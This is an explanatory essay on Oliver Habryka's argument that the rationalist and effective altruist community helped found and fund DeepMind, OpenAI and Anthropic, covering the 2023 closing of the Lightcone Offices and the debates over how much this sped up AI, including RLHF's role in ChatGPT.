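# Oliver Habryka on how rationalists and effective altruists helped speed up AI

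## Habryka, his community and its ties to the three labs

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation in Berkeley, California, behind the internet forum LessWrong. Since 2022 he has said publicly, mostly with hedges, that the rationalists and effective altruists he works among, and his own work for them, may have done harm by their own standards. They set out to protect humanity from advanced AI, but he suspects they helped to found, staff and legitimise DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading companies that build it.

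Rationalists and effective altruists use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The technology they fear most is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and their "timelines" are their estimates of how long it will take to arrive. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, while capabilities research makes the systems more powerful. A good deal of work does both, so research meant to make AI safer can also speed up its development.

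### From the Centre for Effective Altruism to Lightcone

LessWrong grew out of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who was writing by about 2008 on clear thinking and the dangers of machines smarter than people. The readers and organisations that gathered around the site became the rationalist community. Habryka, who grew up in Germany, found it as a teenager. He remembers messaging a friend in capital letters because he had just seen a stranger online admit to being wrong. Commenters on the forum were working out which jobs would earn the most money to give away, and they kept settling on software engineering in the United States. This was one of his reasons for moving there.

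During college he worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and it has become a main source of money and staff for AI safety. He left the Centre unhappy and later complained of a culture in which people deceived one another and few seemed to mind.

By then Yudkowsky had stopped moderating LessWrong, and one aggrieved user was creating hundreds of fake accounts a day to downvote his enemies. The software was so old that moderators had no tools to stop him. On a New Year's Eve walk, Habryka told a fellow user, Matthew Graves, that he was thinking of reviving the site. Graves turned out to hold the title of benevolent dictator for life over LessWrong. He had no plans for the site and told Habryka to go ahead. Habryka spent 2017 rebuilding the software. He also promised the core contributors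 that he would keep the site healthy for five years, because he thought people wouldn't write for a forum they expected to die.

He then spent several years as a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA fund whose grantees include people working alone on alignment. He came to see their job as one of the most depressing in the world, because it involved huge responsibility and hardly any guidance, and was often done in somebody's basement. Meanwhile, when his team asked users what they wanted from LessWrong, users increasingly asked for collaborators and somewhere to work rather than anything to do with the website. So the team renamed itself Lightcone Infrastructure and in August 2021 opened the Lightcone Offices, a free shared workspace in Berkeley for people working on existential risk.

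In the post *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, published when the space closed in March 2023, Habryka put the rent at $70,000 a month and food and drink at about $35,000. He estimated that 500 to 600 people, including guests, had used the space. Three organisations had their main office there. EA funders call this kind of work capacity-building, which means recruiting, training, funding and housing people so that more of them work on AI risk. By 2022 Habryka had been doing it in some form for most of his adult life.

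### One network, few funders

Habryka describes rationalists, effective altruists and alignment researchers as one social network with several labels. Someone who works in one part of it usually has friends in the others, and may well share a group house with them, date one of them, or get their salary from the same funder.

The biggest of those funders was Open Philanthropy. Hao (2025), in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI*, traces it to a 2011 partnership between Good Ventures, through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna give away their fortune, and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky had founded after leaving a hedge fund. Open Philanthropy paid for both the thinkers and one of the labs. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), it recommended $3.75 million over three years for Yudkowsky's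 organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but had held back from a larger grant the year before because it doubted MIRI's approach. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) lists $1,995,425, awarded in March 2017, for an Oxford institute with roots in the same early mailing lists. OpenAI got $30 million that month, eight times MIRI's sum.

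Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and credited EA with his decision to get rich, later became a second rich donor. At the start of 2022 he announced a fund that was to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. Hao cites estimates that EA-backed AI safety funding passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years.

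Money drew people to Berkeley, and within Berkeley to a couple of large offices, one of them Habryka's. He explains that when a group lives off a shared pool of funds, everyone wants to be where others decide how to spend it.

The record consists of acts by particular people: an introduction, several investments, a grant and many job applications. The community was not an organisation that could decide to start an AI company. Its members have argued since 2023 about how differently things would have gone without those acts.

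### DeepMind

Between 2004 and 2009, Yudkowsky's institute started a conference called the Singularity Summit, moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and gained the wealthy investor Peter Thiel as a donor, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist in Britain, and two colleagues were looking for money to build AGI, when few people were interested in AI. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) reported in the New York Times article *Ego, fear and money* that all three had some connection to Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Thiel and his venture firm invested £1.4 million, about $2.25 million, which made him DeepMind's first major investor. Hassabis told the reporters that he had prepared for a year for the meeting at Thiel's house, and that he planned to use chess, which he knew Thiel loved, to get his interest.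 Yudkowsky's introduction presumably helped, since Thiel already supported his institute, but it is hard to say how much.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, came in later. After Skype, he co-founded two organisations devoted to existential risk, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn* lists him as a former investor in and director of DeepMind. Tallinn has said that he took no part in the first round, and that his fund invested in the second and third and ended up with about 1% of the company. He was correcting people who sometimes name him alongside Thiel as if the two had launched the company together.

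Elon Musk, another early investor, picked up the worry about AI from Hassabis. Over lunch at SpaceX, Musk explained that he wanted to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk had not considered that, and soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology. Google later bought DeepMind for $650 million.

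### OpenAI

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought together AI researchers and people who feared AI could cause human extinction. Musk attended, and within weeks he pledged $10 million to the institute for safety research. At the end of that year he helped to start OpenAI. Metz and colleagues trace its founding to events that summer. In July Musk quarrelled at his birthday party with Larry Page, then head of Google, over whether AI would destroy humanity. A few weeks later he had dinner with Sam Altman, who ran a start-up incubator, and several researchers, and that dinner led to OpenAI. Fear of AGI was one motive, and anger at having lost DeepMind to Google was another. The conference had given people a respectable place to discuss that fear, but it did not lead directly to OpenAI.

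Open Philanthropy's part is much better documented, because the funder published its reasoning. In March 2017, it granted OpenAI $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The grant also gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee safety and governance. OpenAI was already more than a year old and had other substantial funding, so it did not need the grant to start or survive. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead, although it noted that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art.

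The disclosures at the end of that document show close ties between Open Philanthropy and OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The effective altruists who worked at OpenAI may have mattered more than the $30 million grant. In an EA Forum discussion, *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, a commenter addressed as Ryan argued that the money was trivial next to their labour, but added that the grant was not the reason most of them were there. Some of them held central positions. Amodei, whom Metz and colleagues describe as having ties to the EA community, led the work on GPT-3, the large language model of 2020. According to Hao, several of the things that made OpenAI famous began as safety projects, including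 research on scaling laws, which predict how models improve with size, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

On 3 February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, quotes the tweet at length, including Altman's claims that Yudkowsky had got many in Altman's circle interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding when the idea was far outside respectable opinion, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". A Bloomberg article that NewsBusters quotes has the first phrase in the same words, along with Altman's remark that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Bloomberg's writer thought this made matters worse for Yudkowsky, since he had by then become the best-known prophet of extinction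 by AI.

Altman may well have written the tweet to needle a critic, and nobody could check the claim "more than anyone else." But the part about DeepMind fits what Metz and colleagues found independently. The part about OpenAI rests on Altman's word, though he was at the dinner and is about as good a witness to that decision as there is.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has the closest ties of the three. Amodei disliked OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft because he thought it was pulling the lab in a commercial direction. He and other researchers tried to get the board to push Altman out, failed, and left. About 15 of them started Anthropic in 2021. Metz and colleagues write that they wanted to build AI under the tight controls that effective altruists favoured. Daniela Amodei, by then married to Karnofsky, became president.

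Anthropic's early money came largely from the same network. Anthropic (2021) announced a first round of $124 million that May. Tallinn led it and Moskovitz took part, as did Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who was not an effective altruist. In 2022, when it had around 40 staff, Anthropic announced a second round of $580 million, led by Bankman-Fried. Tallinn invested again, as did two of Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. A balance sheet that surfaced during FTX's collapse in November 2022 listed a $500 million holding in Anthropic, which would be most of that round. Amazon and Google later committed $6 billion between them, which quickly shrank the community's share of the total, but the community had funded Anthropic when it had researchers and no product.

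The labs also hired through the same channels. Hao writes that people on online EA and AI safety forums urged readers to take jobs at the major labs, and that members of the growing safety community filled jobs at Anthropic and rebuilt OpenAI's safety teams after the departures.

### Why helping a lab looked wise

DeepMind's founders believed they were the right people to protect the world from AI's risks because they understood those risks. Mustafa Suleyman, one of the three, saw no contradiction in this, since they aimed to reduce the technology's downsides and had never planned to stop it. When they sold the company, they insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. They chose Google over Facebook, which had offered the founders more money but refused these conditions.

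Open Philanthropy had a more detailed argument. It expected that safety research would have to happen at a handful of frontier companies to matter, and it named OpenAI and DeepMind as the best examples. It argued that a funder on good terms with such a company could press for alignment work there, and that the connection would also make the subject more legitimate elsewhere and give safety-minded researchers a career path. It also thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on risk.

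This came from the EA habit of reasoning by expected value, which means multiplying the size of a benefit by the chance of getting it. Open Philanthropy said it would spend heavily on a small chance of a very large effect.

A critic in the EA Forum discussion pointed out that this case left out the possibility that the grant might speed up the race to dangerous AI. Karnofsky had already addressed the point in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He granted that faster progress, other things being equal, is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would otherwise have taken its place. Others on LessWrong made a similar argument about DeepMind, saying it was better for DeepMind to build the technology than a hedge fund or a technology giant unaware of the risks. This argument is reasonable if somebody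 else was about to build the technology anyway, but much weaker otherwise.

Anthropic's founders had their own version of the plan, which Habryka disliked and summarised in a message to the users of his offices. The company would do a great deal of capabilities research so that it would be among those with influence when AI became really dangerous, and would then behave more carefully than the others. Habryka did not think the plan was bound to fail, but he thought it depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders. He wrote that in January 2023, soon after watching FTX collapse.

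## October 2022 to March 2023: the doubts and the closing of the offices

Habryka's doubts began before the FTX scandal, though the scandal made them much worse. In October 2022, a month before the exchange failed, he wrote a list of 17 worries about AI, the alignment field and his own work. On 26 January 2023 he posted it in the Lightcone Offices' internal chat to help explain why he was closing them. The list became public in March, when he and his colleague Ben Pace copied their messages into *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*.

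### The October list

Habryka wrote that he had been "feeling a bunch of doom around a bunch of different things" and that neither he nor Lightcone had much sense of direction. He mixed claims about AI with complaints about social life in Berkeley and didn't rank them.

Habryka thought that people who learned AGI could kill everyone had mostly become less careful about building it. In his view, one of the main effects of talking about alignment had been to get people excited about AGI and keen to race towards it. He thought this was bad because humanity's chances of survival go up a good amount with more time. He named no examples, but Musk is a fair one, since he picked up the worry from Hassabis and then invested in DeepMind.

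He also thought that people worried about AGI were responsible for "a very substantial fraction of progress" towards it. He inferred that people who think about AGI all day are much better at advancing it than the average AI researcher. He thought a rival explanation was somewhat less likely: the community attracts clever people who are open to weird ideas and would be good at AI research anyway. In that case, the community may still have steered them into AI, though some might have entered the field without ever reading LessWrong.

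Habryka also worried that much alignment research looked "very suspiciously indistinguishable from capabilities research". He doubted that the two had to overlap so much. He suspected that researchers presented the same work as both because the alignment label gave them credibility with effective altruists, who had a lot of talented people and were socially close to many of the top capabilities researchers. He listed RLHF first among his examples, partly because he expected it to lead to products that would draw money into AI. He had a similar complaint about training models directly on the internet.

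He went further and wrote that a "really substantial fraction" of people doing alignment research mainly wanted to make alignment seem legitimate. He thought good researchers could tell and felt deceived. He also thought this motive led people to argue about the side effects of a piece of research when they should have been asking whether it helped to align an AI.

Once the list was public, other researchers disputed this part in the most detail. A commenter called Thomas guessed that only 10 to 20% of the field was mainly trying to make alignment look legitimate. Habryka's own estimate, counting money and full-time staff, was more like 70%, and he included all of DeepMind's safety work. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, called that "pretty wild". He agreed that some of the work, especially his own, had this purpose and said it was a good thing to do, but he put it at about 10%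 of the effort of DeepMind's alignment teams. Habryka said his impression came from talking to Shah. Shah had probably been describing one project and the people on it, and Habryka accepted that he might have taken this to describe the whole safety team. Another commenter thought part of the remaining gap came from whom each man counted as being in the field.

### What he regretted himself

Together, these worries made Habryka fear that much of the recruiting and community-building around alignment and EA was "net-negative for the world", and that a lot of his own recent work had been bad for it too. The mistakes he saw as his own had less to do with the speed of AI than one might expect.

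Habryka's most prominent doubt was about having made LessWrong look much more respectable, which he worried had narrowed what people felt able to discuss there. One reader was puzzled, having expected respectability to widen the discussion. Another suggested that once a site looks like a mainstream institution, people inside and outside it start to expect mainstream limits on what it publishes.

Habryka had some evidence for this. Several influential people had recently asked him to delete posts and comments or to threaten the people who wrote them. The topics included OpenAI's apparent failure to take alignment very seriously, the use of gene drives against malaria, and research into raising human intelligence. None of the people who complained had left a comment arguing their side. He thought users would have discussed most of this openly seven years earlier. He also thought that some of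 the best remaining ways to avoid extinction, including slowing AI down, had become very hard for the community to consider. So he saw an indirect connection between respectability and AI, in that it is harder to criticise an AI company or plan to slow one down on a forum whose members worry about its reputation.

His other regret was founding the offices. He wrote that the inner circles of the Bay Area had become worse with more money and status around, and he feared that the offices had fixed in place a social hierarchy based on things he didn't care about. He thought it was "probably a terrible mistake" that he had given in to strong pressure to keep out people who were interesting but slightly awkward.

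He also blamed the wider community. He thought effective altruists had recruited so aggressively that they had displaced many rationalists in the Bay Area, who he believed were better equipped to think sanely about alignment. In his view, the field had also begun to treat advanced machine-learning skill as a requirement for entry, and so to adopt the status hierarchy of the people building AI. He said he felt personally threatened by this.

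That last remark is one of several in which he cast doubt on his own motives. He suspected that a good part of the list came from a more ordinary complaint: "I feel alienated by my social environment changing and becoming more professionalized". People who feel this way, he wrote, often cling to habits that no longer suit their surroundings and invent "fancy rationalizations for why they like the way things used to be". This warning applies much more to his judgements about why hundreds of other people do their research than to claims anyone can check, such as who introduced Hassabis to Thiel.

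### FTX and the hotel

Lightcone had meant to move its offices to the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down hotel in Berkeley. Habryka recalls that the purchase agreement dates from 8 November 2022, the day Bankman-Fried insisted on Twitter that FTX had the money. Lightcone was more exposed than most to FTX's collapse. Its income that year included $4 million from FTX's charitable fund, compared with $4.5 million from Open Philanthropy. Tallinn, who had also invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, lent about $16 million for the hotel.

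Habryka took the fraud as confirmation of what he already believed. He wrote that FTX was unusual in its scale but that its causes were "not that far from par for the course". Those causes were a loose commitment to honesty and a habit of pushing ahead with plans because the expected results looked good. He had seen something similar at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and he came to think of its culture as a precursor to FTX. He wrote that he wasn't confident about the details.

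Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher who interviewed Habryka for his podcast about three months after FTX collapsed, said he wouldn't really call FTX an EA organisation, because its business was letting people trade cryptocurrency. Habryka replied that FTX had also run a large EA grant fund and done a lot of political advocacy, and that the fund had spent about half its time in the same Bahamas offices as the exchange. His point about the fund was well supported, but it is less clear that one fraud is strong evidence of how everyone else in the network behaves.

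### The messages of 26 January 2023

Pace announced to the office's users that it would close after Friday 24 March, with a goodbye party that day. Habryka had decided to make a clean break instead of moving everyone to the hotel, and Pace agreed.

Rent and food were most of what the offices cost, but *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* also lists about $5,000 a month for contractors and $75,000 a year for Lightcone's own staff time, for a total of about $116,000 a month, or $1.4 million a year. One commenter took the staff figure as monthly and arrived at $185,000 a month, which is far too high for an ordinary month. The list omits the five or six months when Lightcone rented two floors, and Lightcone later put the total for the whole period at about $3 million. Money seems to have had little to do with the decision to close the offices, since Pace expected that Open Philanthropy would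 have kept paying.

Habryka's reason was that the offices helped the community they served to do more of whatever it was doing, whether that was good or harmful. He had assumed that the people working on alignment, EA and rationality were "roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems", which would make helping them one of the best things anyone could do. He compared it to pouring gas into an engine. He had doubted the assumption for some time, and over the past year he had lost much of his trust.

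He wrote that he gave harm "enough probability" that he could no longer justify the money and effort Lightcone was spending on growing everything around it "pretty indiscriminately". He didn't say how much probability that was, or that harm was the likelier outcome. In the same message he wrote that he was glad about Lightcone's overall effect on the community, and that "in many, maybe even most, future worlds" he would come back to this work with new conviction. For now, he wanted space to reconsider.

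When a user asked him to explain how the offices could be harmful on balance, he replied that he thought the community and its ideas had "played a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He would feel better about a world in which none of the three existed, "though I also feel quite uncertain here". He also wrote that "it does sure feel like" the community had a quite large counterfactual effect on timelines, meaning that AGI would arrive noticeably later without the community's actions. He did not estimate the number of years in the message.

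He was more specific about Anthropic, whose plan required people to trust its leaders. He wrote that he could judge their moral character only marginally better than that of FTX's leaders, and that without that trust, supporting Anthropic just meant "adding another player to an AI arms race". He wasn't accusing Anthropic's leaders of anything. But the plan's harms, faster research and more competition, come early, while its benefits depend on how a few people behave years later. An outsider who can't assess those people has little reason to count on the benefits.

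In March he added in the comments that most of Anthropic's staff worked on capabilities. He said they did so partly to have the best models available for alignment research, but even more to be taken seriously by the other labs and so gain influence over them. He thought this goal "isn't crazy" and gave Anthropic credit for being more open about it than others were.

### Pace's reasons

Pace had his own reasons for closing the offices, several of them practical. Running two sites would have split his attention, since he thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week in a place to know how it was doing. An office is also hard to experiment with, because its users mostly want a desk and to be left alone. He had hoped they would take an interest in each other's growth and start projects together, but with a few exceptions they hadn't. He wrote that people who put their hearts into something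 tend to make songs, stories or in-jokes about it, and soon after the opening he felt that nobody would commit to the offices that fully. He would have preferred something like a permanent festival of workshops and retreats, with a small office attached for independent researchers.

He also complained that FTX, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Centre for Effective Altruism were among the main projects drawing resources from the community. He didn't think they were built on the values he cared about, such as integrity and reducing existential risk. The organisations he believed in, including MIRI, had closed down or gone without support. Too many newcomers seemed to him to want a well-paid job among nice people. One person at the office told him it was often impossible to tell whether a newcomer was curious about some research or was working out how to get rewarded, because the questions sounded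 the same either way.

Part of the problem was whom Habryka let in. He wrote that over the previous year he had mostly judged people by their standing in the EA world, which could come from a big grant or a widely read paper. In the comments, he said that if the offices had existed five years earlier, when Bankman-Fried was starting his first trading firm, he would have let Bankman-Fried work there if asked.

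Pace was less pessimistic than Habryka. For most of this period he thought the community was worth supporting, and he wanted to leave mainly because he thought Lightcone could do something greater. As he understood it, Habryka wanted to ask whether their work was improving the world at all. Before the offices closed, Pace talked to the heads of the three organisations based in them and to 13 other users, and he came away more hopeful, having heard of benefits he hadn't known about. But in a later comment on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, he described the offices as money and effort put into "an ecosystem we later came to regret investing in".

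### The February podcast

Filan interviewed Habryka no later than 5 February 2023, within days of the messages. Filan told listeners at the start that he used the offices for free and had received money from the fund where Habryka made grants. Much of the conversation was about LessWrong, which Habryka praised for changing what people do. He said that hundreds and probably thousands of people had changed careers because of what they had read there about which problems mattered, including AI. But if he was also right that learning about AGI makes people want to build it, some of those career changes contributed to the harm he had described in October.

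Habryka had a new complaint about OpenAI. He said that the meaning of "AI safety" and "AI alignment" had changed drastically within two years, largely because OpenAI had decided to call its models aligned and present them as examples of progress in safety. He didn't consider this fraud, but he called it "something like memetic warfare" because OpenAI had publicized the claim before anyone had properly checked it. One result, he said, was that people would now misread older documents about the importance of alignment as support for something quite different. He offered no evidence that OpenAI had made such a decision, so this is his interpretation of how the company behaved.

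He thought his own side had made the mistake possible. He remembered conversations around 2015 in which people were looking for an unalarming name for the problem of AI killing everyone. They chose deliberately vague terms. A newcomer would imagine something fairly boring and only later find out what it was about, which Habryka called a bit of a "bait and switch". A term chosen to sound harmless could later suit a company with products to sell.

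He also said one of his biggest regrets was how much the community had concentrated in Berkeley, particularly in two large offices, one of them his. He wished he could have had many small groups of 10 to 20 people instead, each with its own culture and funding.

Habryka sounded less sure on some points than he had in October. He had written then that RLHF made things worse in most worlds, but he now told Filan that he was curious whether its contribution was positive or negative. He said he was closing the offices and keeping the hotel because he could reopen something like the offices within about three months if his doubts proved wrong, whereas selling the hotel might cost $2 million in fees and losses.

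### What the offices had done for the labs

Habryka and Pace made the messages public in March mainly because a colleague urged them to. One reader complained that the possibility of the whole community being "incredibly net negative" was "a hell of a take" to bury in a post about office space. A member of the Lightcone team replied that Habryka, Pace and the others were still working through their thoughts and had published the version they could all release quickly.

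Another reader, who recruits people into alignment work in France, asked what the founding of OpenAI more than seven years earlier had to do with closing an office now. One of the post's two authors answered that OpenAI and Anthropic were central players in an extremely bad arms race, and that "a huge component" of the offices was "causing people to work at those organizations" and supporting them in other ways.

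No other statement from these months ties the offices so directly to the labs. It included no names or count of the people involved, and neither man had mentioned it in the January messages. The three organisations based at the offices were not AI labs, and one commenter remembered a strong feeling there that shortening timelines was bad. The statement and the commenter's memory could both be true, since people who disapprove of speeding up AI may still take jobs on a lab's safety team. Whether that speeds up AI depends on what they do there.

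The French reader was surprised, having assumed that Lightcone would simply keep out people whose work it thought harmful. Someone, apparently Pace, answered that Lightcone had been trying to serve the EA community as a whole and didn't get to decide alone who belonged to it. He compared his position to working in a large company's recruitment department, which may be well run but still helps to make the company's product, even if that product is unethical. He had never worked for FTX or OpenAI, but he expected companies like them to keep capturing what he put into the community.

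Some users were sorry to see the offices go. One who had spent a summer there as a trainee estimated that being around other alignment researchers had more than tripled how fast they learned. Another commenter believed that the organisations based there had raised the money for a new office within a few weeks, from the same funders who supported Lightcone. If so, closing the offices ended Lightcone's part in the work but did little to slow the growth that worried Habryka.

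## How much did the community speed AI up? The dispute from 2023 on

Habryka called the community's effect on timelines quite large but gave no figure. After his messages became public in March 2023, readers offered their own estimates. They also argued about whether the world is worse off, which depends on more than the number of years. Getting AGI five years sooner is a serious loss if alignment is hard and more time would help. It might be worth accepting if the people who got there first are more careful than those they displaced.

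### Estimates of the years lost

The question came from a commenter on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* who had dabbled in fringe AI projects before turning to safety research. The commenter had overheard part of a conversation and had the impression that by "quite large" Habryka might mean more than a decade, rather than 6 to 48 months. A second commenter, who was "very angry about what happened", put the expected speed-up at around five years.

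The next answer is probably Habryka's, since the question was addressed to him. The writer called an expected speedup of a decade "quite extreme" and gave about a 3% chance that people close to the rationalists had sped up timelines by more than ten years. The writer also didn't think AGI was bound to come soon whatever anyone did, and so thought the details of who did what could change the date quite a bit.

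One of the people who revived LessWrong was surprised by how low the estimates were, having assumed that others had 10 to 40 years in mind. Somebody replied that, unless hardware stopped improving, computing would become cheap enough within a decade for someone to try what AI companies were already doing.

These are all guesses, and hardly anyone showed how they reached theirs. But they differ less than they seem to, because a person can expect a speed-up of five years on average and still see only a 3% chance that it was more than ten. If the 3% is Habryka's, he thought a speed-up of decades was very unlikely.

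### Would cheaper hardware have drawn others in anyway?

The commenter who had asked the question found ten years hard to believe. As the commenter understood Habryka's view, worry about alignment helped start companies such as DeepMind that aimed openly at AGI. Their ambition made it respectable to spend millions of dollars training general models, and that spending led to better algorithms and chips sooner. The commenter accepted most of this but thought it had brought forward the start of the race much more than the finish.

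If the labs had not existed, video games and other large industries would still have demanded better chips, and graphics cards would have been nearly as good by 2023 as they really were. As computing got cheaper, more people could have afforded to experiment with large models, until one of them convinced investors that the models were promising. Progress would then have been very fast, because researchers would have started with powerful hardware and many easy discoveries still to make. Even if the labs gave the real world a ten-year head start, which the commenter doubted, it would reach AGI less than 48 months before the world without them. That gap allows time for one or two more generations of hardware and for engineering that has to be done in sequence.

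The argument fails if AI progress depends on a long chain of ideas, each building on the last, since cheap chips do little to shorten such a chain. The commenter thought most progress had come from trying things at random and from hardware that made new designs possible. The argument also assumes that chips would have improved at much the same pace without AI, which is plausible for the years when games drove demand but less so now. Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, cites a figure that AI investment made up 39% of US real GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025. If the boom had started later, the chip supply it drives would have grown later too, so the delay could be somewhat longer than the commenter allowed.

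Karen Hao takes nearly the opposite view in *Empire of AI*. She argues that OpenAI's billionaire backers, its ideology and Altman's gift for raising money produced the race to build ever larger models, and that nothing about it was inevitable. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, is also a harsh critic of the labs, but he thinks she is wrong that only OpenAI could have produced such models, because she neglects the steady fall in the cost of computing. A commenter on his history estimated that the community sped AI up by at most 24 to 48 months, since unrelated organisations were already scaling up small models by 2012.

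The hardware argument also bears on the second question. Like Karnofsky when he defended the OpenAI grant, the 2023 commenter expected that labs started by other people would have cared less about safety. In the commenter's view, AI progress had sped up by a few years, but the world had gained several leading labs that at least professed to take safety seriously. The commenter wasn't confident that this was worse overall.

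The commenter who had helped revive LessWrong went further, and would not trade the site's whole history, including the first clear account of the alignment problem, for five years. They remembered 2016 and 2017, when the forum was nearly dead, as a time when it was hard even to consider that OpenAI might be bad for the world. They guessed that direct work on alignment would have been about a hundred times smaller without people writing to one another on LessWrong.

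This is a good reason to value the writing, but the writing didn't require helping the labs. Yudkowsky could have published every essay without introducing Hassabis to Thiel. The trade makes more sense if Habryka was right that merely explaining the danger gets people excited about AGI, because then the warning itself causes some of the speed-up.

### What each lab would have lacked

Much of the evidence for the community's influence is that people knew each other. Key figures met at EA events or shared a house, but this doesn't show that a lab depended on EA, since ambitious AI researchers would have met somewhere. One commenter on Habryka's post listed people who would have worked on AI without LessWrong, including Hassabis, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The list is hard to dispute, but these people still needed money and somewhere to work.

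The case that DeepMind depended on the community is fairly strong, because few investors in 2010 wanted to hear about AGI and the community's contacts led to one who did. DeepMind's ideas also overlapped with the community's. Ngo describes Shane Legg, one of the company's three founders, as an early LessWrong user who had given talks on the risks of AGI before the company existed. Still, Hassabis might have found another backer within a year or two, or pursued the same research at a university or a large company.

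The community probably influenced what OpenAI did more than whether it was founded. Musk's rivalry with Google could have produced a lab without any effective altruists, despite what Altman later tweeted about Yudkowsky, and Open Philanthropy's grant came after the founding. Some of the essential inventions also came from outside the community. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on RLHF, pointed out that mainstream language researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Alec Radford at OpenAI then trained one on large amounts of text, for reasons unrelated to alignment. But according to Ngo, Amodei, who had safety in mind, pushed to scale that work up to GPT-2 and then GPT-3.

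Anthropic would hardly have existed without the community's people and money. But it was founded late, by people who were already building large models at OpenAI. One LessWrong commenter guessed that Anthropic had brought AGI forward by three to five months, mainly because competition from it had probably led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. Someone objected that releasing a product some months early doesn't bring AGI forward by the same number of months. Ngo also credits Anthropic with not releasing its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT. So although Anthropic is the lab with the closest ties to the community, it may well have affected timelines the least.

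### RLHF and the success of ChatGPT

Habryka and Christiano discussed one case, RLHF, in much more detail. In his January 2023 messages, Habryka guessed that RLHF had removed a barrier to selling AI products. He thought this had caused a huge rise in investment, and perhaps an arms race between Microsoft and Google.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published the day before, Christiano (2023) had defended his work from 2017 to 2020. He argued that RLHF added little to what AI companies could earn at the time, because a model that imitates good answers written by people works nearly as well. As the method became more valuable, he argued, it became more certain that someone else would develop it. He thought safety researchers were too few, and not focused enough on speed, to account for much of the total progress. He also thought that doing the work early would let them move on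 sooner to harder methods of supervision.

Habryka answered that he was "very confused" by this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as about $10 billion of investment, and that most of this was due to RLHF. He also said that no other capabilities lab except Anthropic, an OpenAI offshoot, had set up RLHF in the roughly year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which if anything helps his case.

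Christiano credited ChatGPT's success to its free and simple chat window, and to a public that hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He thought people would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 appeared. He also objected to how Habryka assigned credit. If ChatGPT is credited with $10 billion, he argued, and GPT-3, good chips and the existence of Google get similar credit, the total soon exceeds what there is to explain. He thought he and Habryka had a standing disagreement, in which he put more weight on fundamentals and Habryka put more on accident.

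The gap narrowed once Habryka explained that he estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. An extra $10 billion was then an increase of only 2 to 5%, which Christiano readily accepted. Christiano estimated that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed it by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted went much more directly into AGI than most AI spending, and his estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He was at least as worried about Microsoft and Google joining the race, because he considered them less careful than the existing labs.

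Even Habryka's figure of sixteen weeks is small compared with the estimates for the community as a whole. It is about a sixteenth of five years, though ChatGPT was by his account the biggest AI product so far. Anyone who believes the community sped AI up by five years must therefore attribute most of that to other causes, presumably the founding of the labs and the decision to build very large models. Christiano more or less agreed. He thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm concerned their part in training language models in the first place, not RLHF.

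Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* looked for a cleaner test of what RLHF had added. OpenAI had released two similar models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and had used RLHF only on the second. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. A user who had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002 found ChatGPT much better, but this is weak evidence of RLHF's effect because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying training data.

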